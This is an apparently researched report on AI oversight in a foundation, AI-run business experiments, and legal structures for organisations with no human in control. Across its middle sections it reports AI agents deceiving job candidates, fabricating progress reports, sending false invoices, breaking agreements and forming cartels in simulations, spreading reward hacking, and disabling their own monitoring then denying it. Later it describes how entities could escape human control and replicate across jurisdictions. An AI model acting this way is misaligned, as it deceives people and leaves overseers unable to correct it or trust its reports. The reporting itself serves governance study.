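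Other boards have given AI more influence. Some have reportedly used it to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. If Ana and Ben disagreed about a grant and agreed to vote as the system recommended, their votes would be valid, but the system would have decided the matter. At one company, a director instead asks AI to argue against every proposed acquisition, which gives the board more to think about before it votes.

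There is less evidence on non-profit boards. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Governance and AI* reports its author's impression that only a small percentage of non-profit directors are doing anything about AI's effects on their organisations. Non-profit boards may also be weaker to begin with. Gupta Governance Institute's *Control Without Ownership* summarises research by the finance professor Katharina Lewellen, who argues that non-profit hospitals have weaker boards than for-profit ones.

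### Checking fewer decisions properly

The example foundation's directors cannot read all 2,000 applications, but they can choose which to read. Suppose they give away $2.2 million a year: eight grants of $150,000, eight of $50,000 and sixty of $10,000. The eight largest make up 55 per cent of the money. If only those eight need a board vote, and the directors spend half their meeting time on them, each grant gets 45 minutes instead of 22 seconds.

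A spending threshold doesn't bring the 1,924 applicants whom the system turns down to the board, because their cases involve no payment. The board can review a random sample of these refusals instead. If a share *p* of refusals is wrong, a sample of *n* will contain at least one wrong refusal with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reviewing five refusals a month, or 60 a year, at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours a year, or less than seven hours per director.

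If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Directors who recognise only two-thirds of the errors they see still have an 87 per cent chance of finding one. If only 1 per cent of refusals are wrong, even directors who recognise every error have just a 45 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling can therefore reveal frequent mistakes, but it will not help most of the applicants who are wrongly refused. The board should also take extra samples from small groups, such as applicants who write in Spanish, because a general sample may include only one or two of them.

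Reviewers should reach their own decision before they see the system's recommendation. *Bias in the Loop* cites research showing that people who work alone tend to make scattered errors, while people who start from automated suggestions make more systematic ones. If two reviewers agree with the recommendation after reading it first, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

For a stronger check, the foundation could once a year have an experienced grant-maker with no tie to Ana or the supplier assess 100 applications without seeing the system's answers. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 33 hours. Good reviewers sometimes disagree about a grant, so the board should look into each difference before counting it as an error. A second AI system would be cheaper, but it might share the first one's faults.

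### Signs of a rubber stamp

Directors who rarely override an AI system may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the system may make few mistakes. To tell which, they need an independent estimate of its errors. If blind review suggests that about 100 of the year's 2,000 decisions were wrong, and the foundation's own people reversed two, they caught at most 2 per cent of the mistakes.

| Record | Sign of a rubber stamp | Possible innocent explanation |
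|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The directors change almost nothing, although independent review keeps finding errors | The directors disagree with the reviewer for reasons they have written down |
| Questions | The minutes show no questions, or only questions that the system drafted | The directors put their questions to Ana before the meeting |
| Time | The directors approve a long list minutes after receiving it | The list contains only routine renewals |
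| Reversals after complaints | No complaint ever changes a decision, and the system writes the replies | A human looked at each complaint afresh and found it weak |
| Planted errors | The directors approve applications that plainly break the foundation's own criteria | The planted errors were too subtle for a fair test |

The most direct way to test whether directors review the recommendations is to plant errors in them. The independent reviewer could add ten false recommendations to the year's lists, such as a grant to a charity that closed in 2023, and make sure that the foundation pays none of them. If the directors miss nine of the ten, they are not reviewing the lists, even if the minutes record that they did.

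The foundation needs to create these records as it goes along. Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report, what they used it for and how they verified the result. The records can also hurt the directors who keep them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin warns that prompts, outputs and chat logs may become evidence in litigation, and Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* describes the board's records as both the plaintiff's main evidence and the company's main defense. But a director who kept few records to avoid blame would struggle to show that she had supervised anything. In *Stern*, the trustees had no committee minutes from a period of more than ten years because the committees had not met.

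## How well do AI systems run organisations today?

How closely a board needs to check an AI system depends partly on how well the system does the job. As of December 2026, AI agents can keep a small business open for months, hire staff and deal with suppliers, but most agents that researchers have tested with real money have made a loss. The main exception is the AI company Anthropic's group of office vending machines, which became profitable after a poor start. There is much less evidence about charities, whose results are also harder to measure.

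### Anthropic's vending machines

In 2025 Anthropic put an agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius lost money, was talked into selling employees tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In its first report, published in June 2025, Anthropic credited Claudius with finding suppliers for unusual products, but concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run a vending business.

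The second phase went better. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave it software for keeping customer records, and added machines in New York and London. By December 2025 the business was profitable, as The Decoder reported, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

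Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop Claudius giving so much away, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents were also ready to agree a price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

Customers could still manipulate the newer versions. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. This weakness would be serious in a grant-making foundation, because every applicant has a reason to argue for money and the foundation has to refuse most of them.

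### A shop with human staff

Andon Labs, the AI safety start-up that set up those vending machines, later signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

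Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the title "de facto CEO" and also said that it owned the shop, but an AI system cannot own anything. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It takes broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board", meaning its advisers at Andon Labs.

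The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, suggests that humans at Andon Labs made some of the decisions, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses had no human "decision-makers". An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

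Humans had therefore both prompted and approved the decision. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone.

Employees' accounts also suggest that Luna manages lightly. One told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in which another employee, Felix, said "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He still thought Luna was a "decent manager" because it was flexible when staff needed time off.

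Luna made more serious mistakes while setting up the shop. It did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that knowing this would make them less likely to accept, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. It also mishandled staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

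The founders were right. By mid-September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. A visiting reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. A human manager might have lost money too, since a new shop has to pay for fittings and stock before it sells much. Andon Labs had no similar human-run shop to compare it with.

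Andon Labs also has a Stockholm café managed by an agent called Mona. Two weeks after it opened, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented it as a success. Two weeks of sales are weak evidence of whether a café can pay its rent, especially when its unusual manager attracts visitors.

### Start-ups staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried replacing the staff as well as the manager. In 2025 he founded HurumoAI, a start-up whose employees were AI agents he had built on the Lindy.AI platform. Its product was Sloth Surf, an app that procrastinates online on the user's behalf. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025) reports that the agents fabricated progress reports and planned company outings in the wilderness.

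Ratliff told *Scientific American* that the agents did produce an app but needed a lot of human engineering. A human technical adviser helped him deal with agents that could not remember earlier conversations, according to a summary of Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2025). For a board, the agents' invented reports are more worrying than their slow work, because directors who meet four times a year depend on reports to learn what happens between meetings.

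In July 2026 the research company Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app, $350 and a computer for 24 hours. The agent made some useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* puts the total loss at $447. The agent's cash fell by only about $100, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

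In a larger test in September, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled all the invoices. Meta's Muse paused itself for more than 40 hours.

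The newest test has stricter rules. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs let three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that the agents had bank accounts, payment software and web hosting, but could not contact strangers to sell to them. They also had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds. All fifteen businesses lost money. The totals below are sums of the individual business results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

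| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the losses are weak evidence that the models could not run a business over a longer period. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first by average profit because it spent the least, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models.

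### Winning by breaking agreements

Simulations can run for longer. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, and dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. The score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a related version, several models compete with one another.

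In a simulated vending competition that Andon Labs reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and made false statements to suppliers.

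A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 had behaved similarly. It invented a competing quote to get a better price from a supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely stopped using such tactics, so newer models do not always behave better.

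Models might act differently when real suppliers and customers are involved, although the false invoices in September suggest that they can still behave badly when the money is real. The July result also shows the risk to a foundation of choosing a model by its score, because the most profitable of the three models broke the most agreements.

### Cases from the non-profit world

The best-known charitable experiment is the AI Village, run by AI Digest. In April 2025, AI Digest gave four agents a computer each and a shared chat, and asked them to choose a charity and raise money for it. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, all of which are now far behind the best models. They chose Helen Keller International, a health charity, and set up a fundraising page. The experiment raised about $2,000.

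That sum is hard to interpret because the public could watch the agents at work and talk to them. Some donors may have given because they enjoyed the experiment, and a human volunteer with the same page but no audience might have raised less. The agents also did only the fundraising, while the staff of an established charity decided how to spend the money.

Some small organisations, including E5 Enclave and Frynds, say that AI agents run them, but such descriptions can leave out a lot, as the case of Andon Market shows. Any that are American non-profit corporations also need human directors.

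A charity's annual tax return names its directors and officers but does not show who made the decisions. The smallest public charities file only a short electronic notice that names one principal officer. To test a claim that agents run an organisation, an outsider would need a log of its decisions showing which ones a human suggested, changed or approved. A user of the technology forum Hacker News asked Andon Market for such a log, and Luna's post in reply gave a general description and examples from one week.

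### Why a charity is harder to score than a shop

Anyone can see that Andon Market is losing money, but the example foundation has no comparable figure to show how well it is run. It exists to give money away, so a large surplus might mean only that it made too few grants. If its AI system refused all 2,000 applicants, the endowment would grow and the accounts would look excellent. The same flaw let GPT-6.2 Astra win a business contest without selling anything, but there the sales column made the problem obvious.

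When the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine gave away its stock, the failure was also obvious because the money ran out. If applicants talked the foundation's system into funding weak projects, the foundation would still spend its usual $2.2 million a year, and its accounts would show 76 grants to registered charities, much as they would in a good year.

A charity's results also take longer to appear. A shopkeeper knows by the evening what the shop sold, while a scholarship may take ten years to affect someone's career. By then the foundation may have replaced its software many times. Even if the result is good, the grant may have made little difference, because the recipient might have found the money elsewhere.

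Since the foundation cannot wait ten years, it will probably give its system a measure it can use now. Suppose the foundation wants to help children learn to read, and tells the system to favour projects that reach the most children. Two charities each ask for $10,000. One plans a reading festival for 500 children, of whom 5 will learn to read as a result. The other plans a year of tutoring for 40 children, of whom 20 will learn.

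| | Festival | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Children reached | 500 | 40 |
| Cost per child reached | $20 | $250 |
| Children who learn to read | 5 | 20 |
| Cost per child who learns to read | $2,000 | $500 |

The system would choose the festival, which costs less than a twelfth as much on the foundation's measure but four times as much for each child who learns to read. It would have followed its instructions exactly. A human programme officer with the same target might make the same choice, but she might also tell the board that the target was bad. An AI system might also warn the board if someone had asked it to look for such problems.

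Charities will adapt to the measure as well. Once applicants learn that the foundation counts children reached, tutoring projects will add a festival or count every child in the school. The foundation's figures would then improve each year without any more children learning to read.

The foundation can check whether the system paid the right charity, followed the eligibility rules and replied on time. It is harder to check whether the system chose well. To investigate this, the foundation could take 120 small applications that reviewers consider about equally good, fund 60 of them by lot, and compare the two groups two years later. With so few grants, the comparison would detect only large effects, but it would give the board some evidence about whether its money helped, which the system's own rankings cannot provide.

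### When agents cheat or avoid checks

In the reading example, the system honestly follows a bad measure. An agent may also cheat by getting credit for a task without doing it properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating spreads between agents. In experiments with six leading models, most agents that rarely cheated on their own did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.

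A foundation might have one agent check applicants' accounts, another rank the applicants and a third review the ranking. If the first agent marked accounts as checked without opening them, the others might begin to skip work too. The foundation would then be wrong to treat their agreement as three separate checks. Vaid's experiments did not involve grant-making, so how often this would happen in a foundation is unknown.

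Agents have also interfered with the systems meant to monitor them. In October 2026, ABC News reported two recent cases at OpenAI (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

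The foundation's directors would face the same risk with fewer engineers to notice it. An agent told to "clear the backlog by Friday" might turn off a slow logging tool, and the next report to the board would omit the decisions made while the tool was off. Asking the agent what happened might not help, so someone has to compare the foundation's tamper-proof records with the bank's list of payments, which comes from outside the system.

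## Can an organisation be set up with no human in control?

An American founder can probably set up a limited liability company (LLC) that no human controls, although no court appears to have ruled on one. A non-profit corporation is harder to set up this way, because the law normally requires it to have human directors.

The people behind Andon Market and similar experiments could overrule the AI agent or switch it off, so these experiments don't settle the question. Under the stricter test in LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), an algorithm controls an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it.

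### How an agreement gives a program legal effect

An LLC's operating agreement can make legal rights depend on a computer program's output. Some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the result binds the owners even if none of them understands the details. An agreement could go further and require the company to do whatever a particular program decides.

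The legal scholar Shawn Bayern built a method on this idea. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, made the first version of the argument, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the program determines.
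3. The founder transfers to the LLC the program's equipment and any intellectual property it needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC is the legal person and the program is still property, but nobody inside the LLC can overrule the program. Bayern calls this a very close surrogate for legal personhood. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer if someone sued the company, or the company would lose by default.

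Banks are a practical obstacle, since an American bank must identify a human who controls a corporate customer. In a 2014 article, Bayern pointed to Bitcoin, a digital currency that software can hold and send without a bank. A program that ran vending machines could hire someone to restock them, verify the work, and then pay in Bitcoin.

Some founders might have charitable reasons for wanting an organisation with no human in control. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to preserve digital records for ever, as the Internet Archive does, but doesn't trust future managers to keep to the mission. LoPucki, who is otherwise alarmed by such organisations, accepts that they might follow donors' instructions more faithfully than traditional foundations do.

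Following the founder's instructions so faithfully could also cause problems. If the founder of the example foundation gave a program fixed instructions to fund treatment for one disease, and doctors later eliminated the disease, the program might keep paying for treatment that nobody needed or stop making grants altogether. A human board could look for a related cause instead.

### The 90-day rule

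The founder's withdrawal is the most disputed step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute. Under that act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member.

Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change this rule. The act's list of provisions that an agreement cannot override includes a court's power to dissolve a company in certain cases, but not the 90-day rule. An official comment on the 2013 version also describes the dissolution rules as defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or a state agency. On this reading, a founder could extend the 90 days to 900 years.

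New York's statute supports this reading more directly, because it allows 180 days without members "or such other period as is provided for" in the operating agreement. Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and, according to Bayern, sets no default deadline for finding a new one after the last member leaves.

These provisions have ordinary uses. When the last member of a family company dies, the agreement may give the children 30 days to decide whether to join. The company has no members in the meantime, and the law has good reason to let it continue. Lawyers also form "shelf" companies in advance and add members when a client needs one. In both cases the LLC exists without members but someone expects members to join, whereas Bayern's company would never have any.

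A dissolved LLC still exists while someone collects its assets and pays its debts, which can take years, and Bayern suggests that a program could manage even this stage. A foundation would gain little from this, because a company that is winding up is supposed to finish its business.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second method avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the program's decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both, so each company's only member is the other.

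Delaware's corporation statute prevents a company from voting shares in another company that controls it. According to Bayern, the typical LLC statute has no such rule. The two LLCs would hardly need to vote anyway, because their agreements already set out who decides. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can last without members but accepts the two-LLC version, since an LLC's member may itself be a company.

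A's only member is B, and B does what the program decides, so the program might be able to amend A's agreement by giving B's consent and remove any limits the founder had written. The founder could prevent this by requiring an outsider's approval for amendments, which the uniform act allows, but if the outsider were human, a human would again have some control.

Another option is to keep human members but make them powerless, so a statute that requires members does not guarantee that any human is in control. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them to vote against every change, so at most 980 can vote in favour. In a simpler version, the members are four supporters of the project who can interfere with the program only by unanimous consent and who promise one another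 not to interfere.

### Would a court stop it?

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of Bayern's first method, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the LLC statutes presuppose human control and that courts would refuse to recognise a company without it. New York, for example, defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". In Scherer's view, a company that loses its last member no longer fits this definition and so stops being an LLC.

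Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute allows a period without members. If the definition permits 180 days without a member, it cannot determine how long such a period may last.

Scherer also points out that the New York statute refers to a manager as "him or her" and takes this as a sign that the legislature expected natural persons to have ultimate control. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and that legislatures often use such pronouns loosely.

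A broader objection is that a company with no humans in it is absurd, and that courts avoid reading statutes in ways that produce absurd results. Bayern asks what a judge would do about such a company. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. The seller has received the full price, so there is no obvious reason to give the seller the house back as well. The neighbours would struggle to show that anyone had wronged them.

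This is a good argument for upholding the sale, but a weaker one for letting the company continue, because a court could uphold every past contract and still order the company to wind up. Bayern accepts that the state could seek to dissolve it.

Bayern also argues from the history of the one-person company, which lawyers once thought an abuse of statutes written for groups but which courts came to accept. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), Britain's House of Lords recognised such a company, although many people believed that Parliament had not intended to allow it. But Mr Salomon could answer questions and sign documents, so a judge could accept a company like his and still reject one with no human behind it.

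The pair of LLCs is in a stronger legal position than the memberless LLC because each company has a member, as the definition requires. But Scherer's point about the purpose of the statutes still applies, because a judge who thought that humans must have ultimate control would find no human in control of either company.

In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British versions of these methods, and no American court appears to have decided the question since. One reason may be that operating agreements are private, so an outsider may not know there is anything to challenge.

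### Non-profit and foreign alternatives

In Switzerland, the foundation is an obvious candidate because it never has members. The Swiss legal scholar Daniel Häusermann, a co-author of *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, has studied whether an autonomous system could operate one. The foundation's purpose could be to provide a service through software, as long as somebody benefits. If its only purpose were to keep the software running, the authorities might reject it for having no beneficiaries.

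A Swiss foundation must also have a board of trustees. Only humans may sit on it, although some scholars dispute this. Federal guidance calls for at least three trustees. The trustees may let software make management decisions, but this may expose them to more liability than delegating to people. Trustees who properly delegate to human managers are generally liable only if they fail to choose, instruct and supervise them with care. If they delegated to software, a court might refuse them this protection and hold them liable for its decisions as if they had made them themselves. A government authority supervises the foundation throughout its life.

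German lawyers have debated the memberless company since 1915. A German limited company, or GmbH, can lose its only member, for example by inheriting its own shares when its owner dies. Most scholars think it can then exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection to letting it continue permanently is that it has nobody to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues reply that an autonomous system could make them. Another is that it would evade the law on foundations, which already covers ownerless property in Germany. In any case, a GmbH's directors must be natural persons.

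Bayern and colleagues also state that a GmbH's member must be human, but LoPucki treats companies as eligible in a survey. LoPucki seems to be right, since German companies often own GmbHs as subsidiaries.

Britain's rule that every company must have a human director does not apply to a limited liability partnership (LLP), which has no board and needs only two members, both of which may be companies. If both members left, the LLP would not dissolve automatically, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. Because members have to authenticate the accounts, the registrar could also eventually strike the LLP off for failing to file them. An LLP would suit a charity badly, because the statute requires its founders to be carrying on a business with a view to profit.

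Reyes notes that several American states have changed their business law to accommodate firms that operate entirely through code. Vermont, for instance, lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and programs called smart contracts can carry out transactions on it automatically.

Wyoming's 2021 act on decentralised autonomous organisations, as passed, let smart contracts manage an LLC, but the LLC needed at least one member and the contracts had to be updatable. The state's Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act of 2024 is closer to what a charity's founder would want. It allows a non-profit body to govern itself through smart contracts without a board, but the body must have at least 100 members.

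That number offers less protection than it seems to, because a company can count as a member. LoPucki found that a founder could form an entity for as little as $70, so 100 might cost $7,000. But a court might well decide that 100 shell companies from one founder were not a genuine association, since the act requires members to join by mutual consent.

Offshore laws are also flexible. A 2017 Cayman Islands law created the foundation company, which can stop having members if it has a supervisor to oversee its directors. The directors may be companies, but a licensed local provider must serve as secretary. The Marshall Islands lets blockchain-based organisations register as non-profit LLCs, which again have members instead of a board.

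| Form | Needed at formation | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American LLC without members | A founder, who may be a company | Nobody, if the agreement can override the deadline for finding a member |
| Two American LLCs that own each other | A founder, who may be a company | No human; each LLC is the other's member |
| Delaware non-profit corporation | An incorporator, which may be a company | At least one human director, unless the certificate validly replaces the board |
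| Wyoming blockchain LLC | At least one member, which may be a company | At least one member |
| Wyoming non-profit association | At least 100 members, which may include companies | At least 100 members, but no board |
| Cayman foundation company | A founding member, directors and a licensed secretary | Directors, a licensed secretary and, if it has no members, a supervisor |
| Marshall Islands non-profit LLC | At least one member | At least one member, but no board |
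| Swiss foundation | A founder and, in practice, three human trustees | Three human trustees, under state supervision |
| British company | At least one member and one human director | At least one member and one human director |
| British LLP | Two members, which may be companies | Two members, to be stable |
| German GmbH | At least one member and one human director | At least one human director; most scholars also require a member |

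Even where the law requires a human, that person may have little power. LoPucki examined company forms in eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that five required some kind of human representative. In most of these, the representative seemed to be only an agent whom the controlling entity could replace at will. An Indian limited liability partnership, for example, must designate two individuals, but the statute only makes them responsible for tasks such as filing documents and liable for penalties.

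There is also an established market in directors who follow instructions. LoPucki cites press reports of two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. A director with that many companies would have less than half an hour a year for each.

### A foundation run by its own subsidiary

A founder might try to combine a non-profit corporation, which needs no members, with an LLC, which needs no board.

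LoPucki tested part of this in Delaware by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gave it no board and put an LLC in charge. The state accepted the filing, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing. Bayern had thought an autonomous corporation impossible because directors must be natural persons. LoPucki argued that this rule matters only if a corporation has directors, and that section 141(a) lets its certificate do without them.

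The founder of the example foundation could copy this arrangement. The foundation's certificate would provide that the foundation has no board and that a company called Grants LLC manages it. The LLC's operating agreement would require it to follow the AI system's decisions. The foundation would be the LLC's only member, so it would own the company that manages it, and no human would hold a position in either.

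Grants LLC can receive the board's powers because, unlike the software, it is a legal person. Delaware courts also hold that a company that validly acts under one section of the corporation law need not satisfy another section that governs a different way of reaching the same result. The founder could cite that principle if someone claimed that the LLC was only a device to avoid the rule about human directors.

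The arrangement is still risky. LoPucki's experiment showed that a filing office would accept the certificate, but it did not show that a court would uphold it. A human also controlled the LLC, so the experiment did not test control by software. If Grants LLC took over the board's duties and then breached them, it might have no money of its own to pay damages, and its only owner would be the foundation it had harmed.

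The LLC could hire a person to sign the foundation's tax return, but it could not truthfully tell a bank that this person controlled the foundation.

Two LLCs that own each other would avoid the corporation statute, but they might not get a charity's tax exemption. An exempt LLC's members must be non-profits, so each LLC's exemption would depend on the other's status, and the IRS might refuse to approve either one first.

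### Which state's rules apply

A founder who wants to avoid human directors can form the organisation somewhere other than where it will work. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state where an entity was formed to relations among the entity and its members, directors and officers. If the example foundation is a Delaware corporation with its only office in Ohio, Delaware law normally determines who may manage it. Ohio law still applies to its lease, its employees and any fraud it commits in the state.

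In *McDermott, Inc. v. Lewis* (1987), a Delaware subsidiary held shares in its parent, a Panamanian company. Delaware law would have barred the subsidiary from voting those shares, but Panamanian law allowed it in limited circumstances. The Delaware Supreme Court applied Panamanian law because the vote concerned the parent's internal affairs.

Bayern relies on the doctrine to argue that only one state needs to accept autonomous LLCs. A founder anywhere in the country could form one there, and other states would probably recognise it.

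The doctrine has exceptions. California applies some of its own rules to companies incorporated elsewhere that do most of their business in California, and New York applies parts of its law on directors' liability to corporations formed outside the state. Several European countries have traditionally required a company to incorporate where it has its headquarters. The European Court of Justice weakened that approach in *Centros* (1999), when it held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company merely because the company did all its business in Denmark.

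LoPucki thinks such exceptions would have little effect on an algorithmic entity. Most of them govern relations among shareholders, directors and officers. An entity run by software may have none of these people, or only some who follow its instructions.

### Competition for registrations

Bayern has written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked autonomous companies. LoPucki disagrees, because governments earn money from registering companies. Filing fees and franchise taxes supplied 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that imposed new restrictions would lose some of this income, and founders could still form the same kind of company in another state or country.

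An existing entity could also move by forming a new company elsewhere, transferring its assets to it and dissolving the old one, without moving its computers or staff. It could also make copies of itself as a precaution. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one copy surviving would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

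Bayern and LoPucki also disagree about how much this matters. Bayern argues that a program with one willing human owner can already do nearly everything an autonomous LLC could, so removing the owner adds little risk. LoPucki replies that even an unscrupulous owner would refuse to do some things, and that the state can put an owner in prison. The threat of prison doesn't deter a program, which is also easier to copy than a human manager. LoPucki expects criminals and terrorists to benefit most, and regards algorithmic entities as a threat to humanity.

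The difference is smaller for an ordinary foundation, but it still exists. A human director who has left everything to software can still switch it off if a newspaper story embarrasses her or a colleague persuades her. If the founder has withdrawn, outsiders have nobody inside the foundation to persuade.

LoPucki's prediction that states would not restrict algorithmic entities looks partly wrong. In 2026, Tennessee excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and legislators in Ohio and Missouri considered bills to bar AI systems from management posts. Tennessee's law would not obviously affect Bayern's methods, because the LLC is the legal person and the program is only its property. Ohio's bill refers to any legal entity, but a Delaware company could argue under the internal affairs doctrine that the bill does not apply to it.

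Delaware is a better test of the theory because it has so much to gain from new registrations. Its 2026 draft law for AI-managed companies would dissolve a company that had no member, so competition has not led the state to propose dropping the member requirement altogether. A founder who disliked this condition could still try an ordinary LLC.

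## What would a law for AI-run organisations contain?

A law for AI-run organisations would have to settle who may own one, how much money it must hold, when its acts have legal effect, and who pays for the harm it does. The most detailed American attempt is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June. It would create a new kind of legal person, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent in charge. A charity could probably own an AIC, but the draft does not ban AICs from distributing profits, so an AIC would be non-profit only as long as its owner was.

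### One owner and an AI manager

Under the draft, the legal person is the AIC rather than the software that runs it. The company could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI agent, which the draft calls the manager, would run its business. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts towards "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The public certificate that creates the company must state that an AI agent manages it.

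An AIC must be managed by an AI agent. If it loses its manager, the owner must run the company and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. After 30 days without one, a court may dissolve the company at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. A charity that switched off a faulty system would therefore have 30 days to replace it.

Each AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. The member may be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. During the trial period, however, only entities may apply, so a person acting alone could not start an AIC, although press accounts usually mention individuals.

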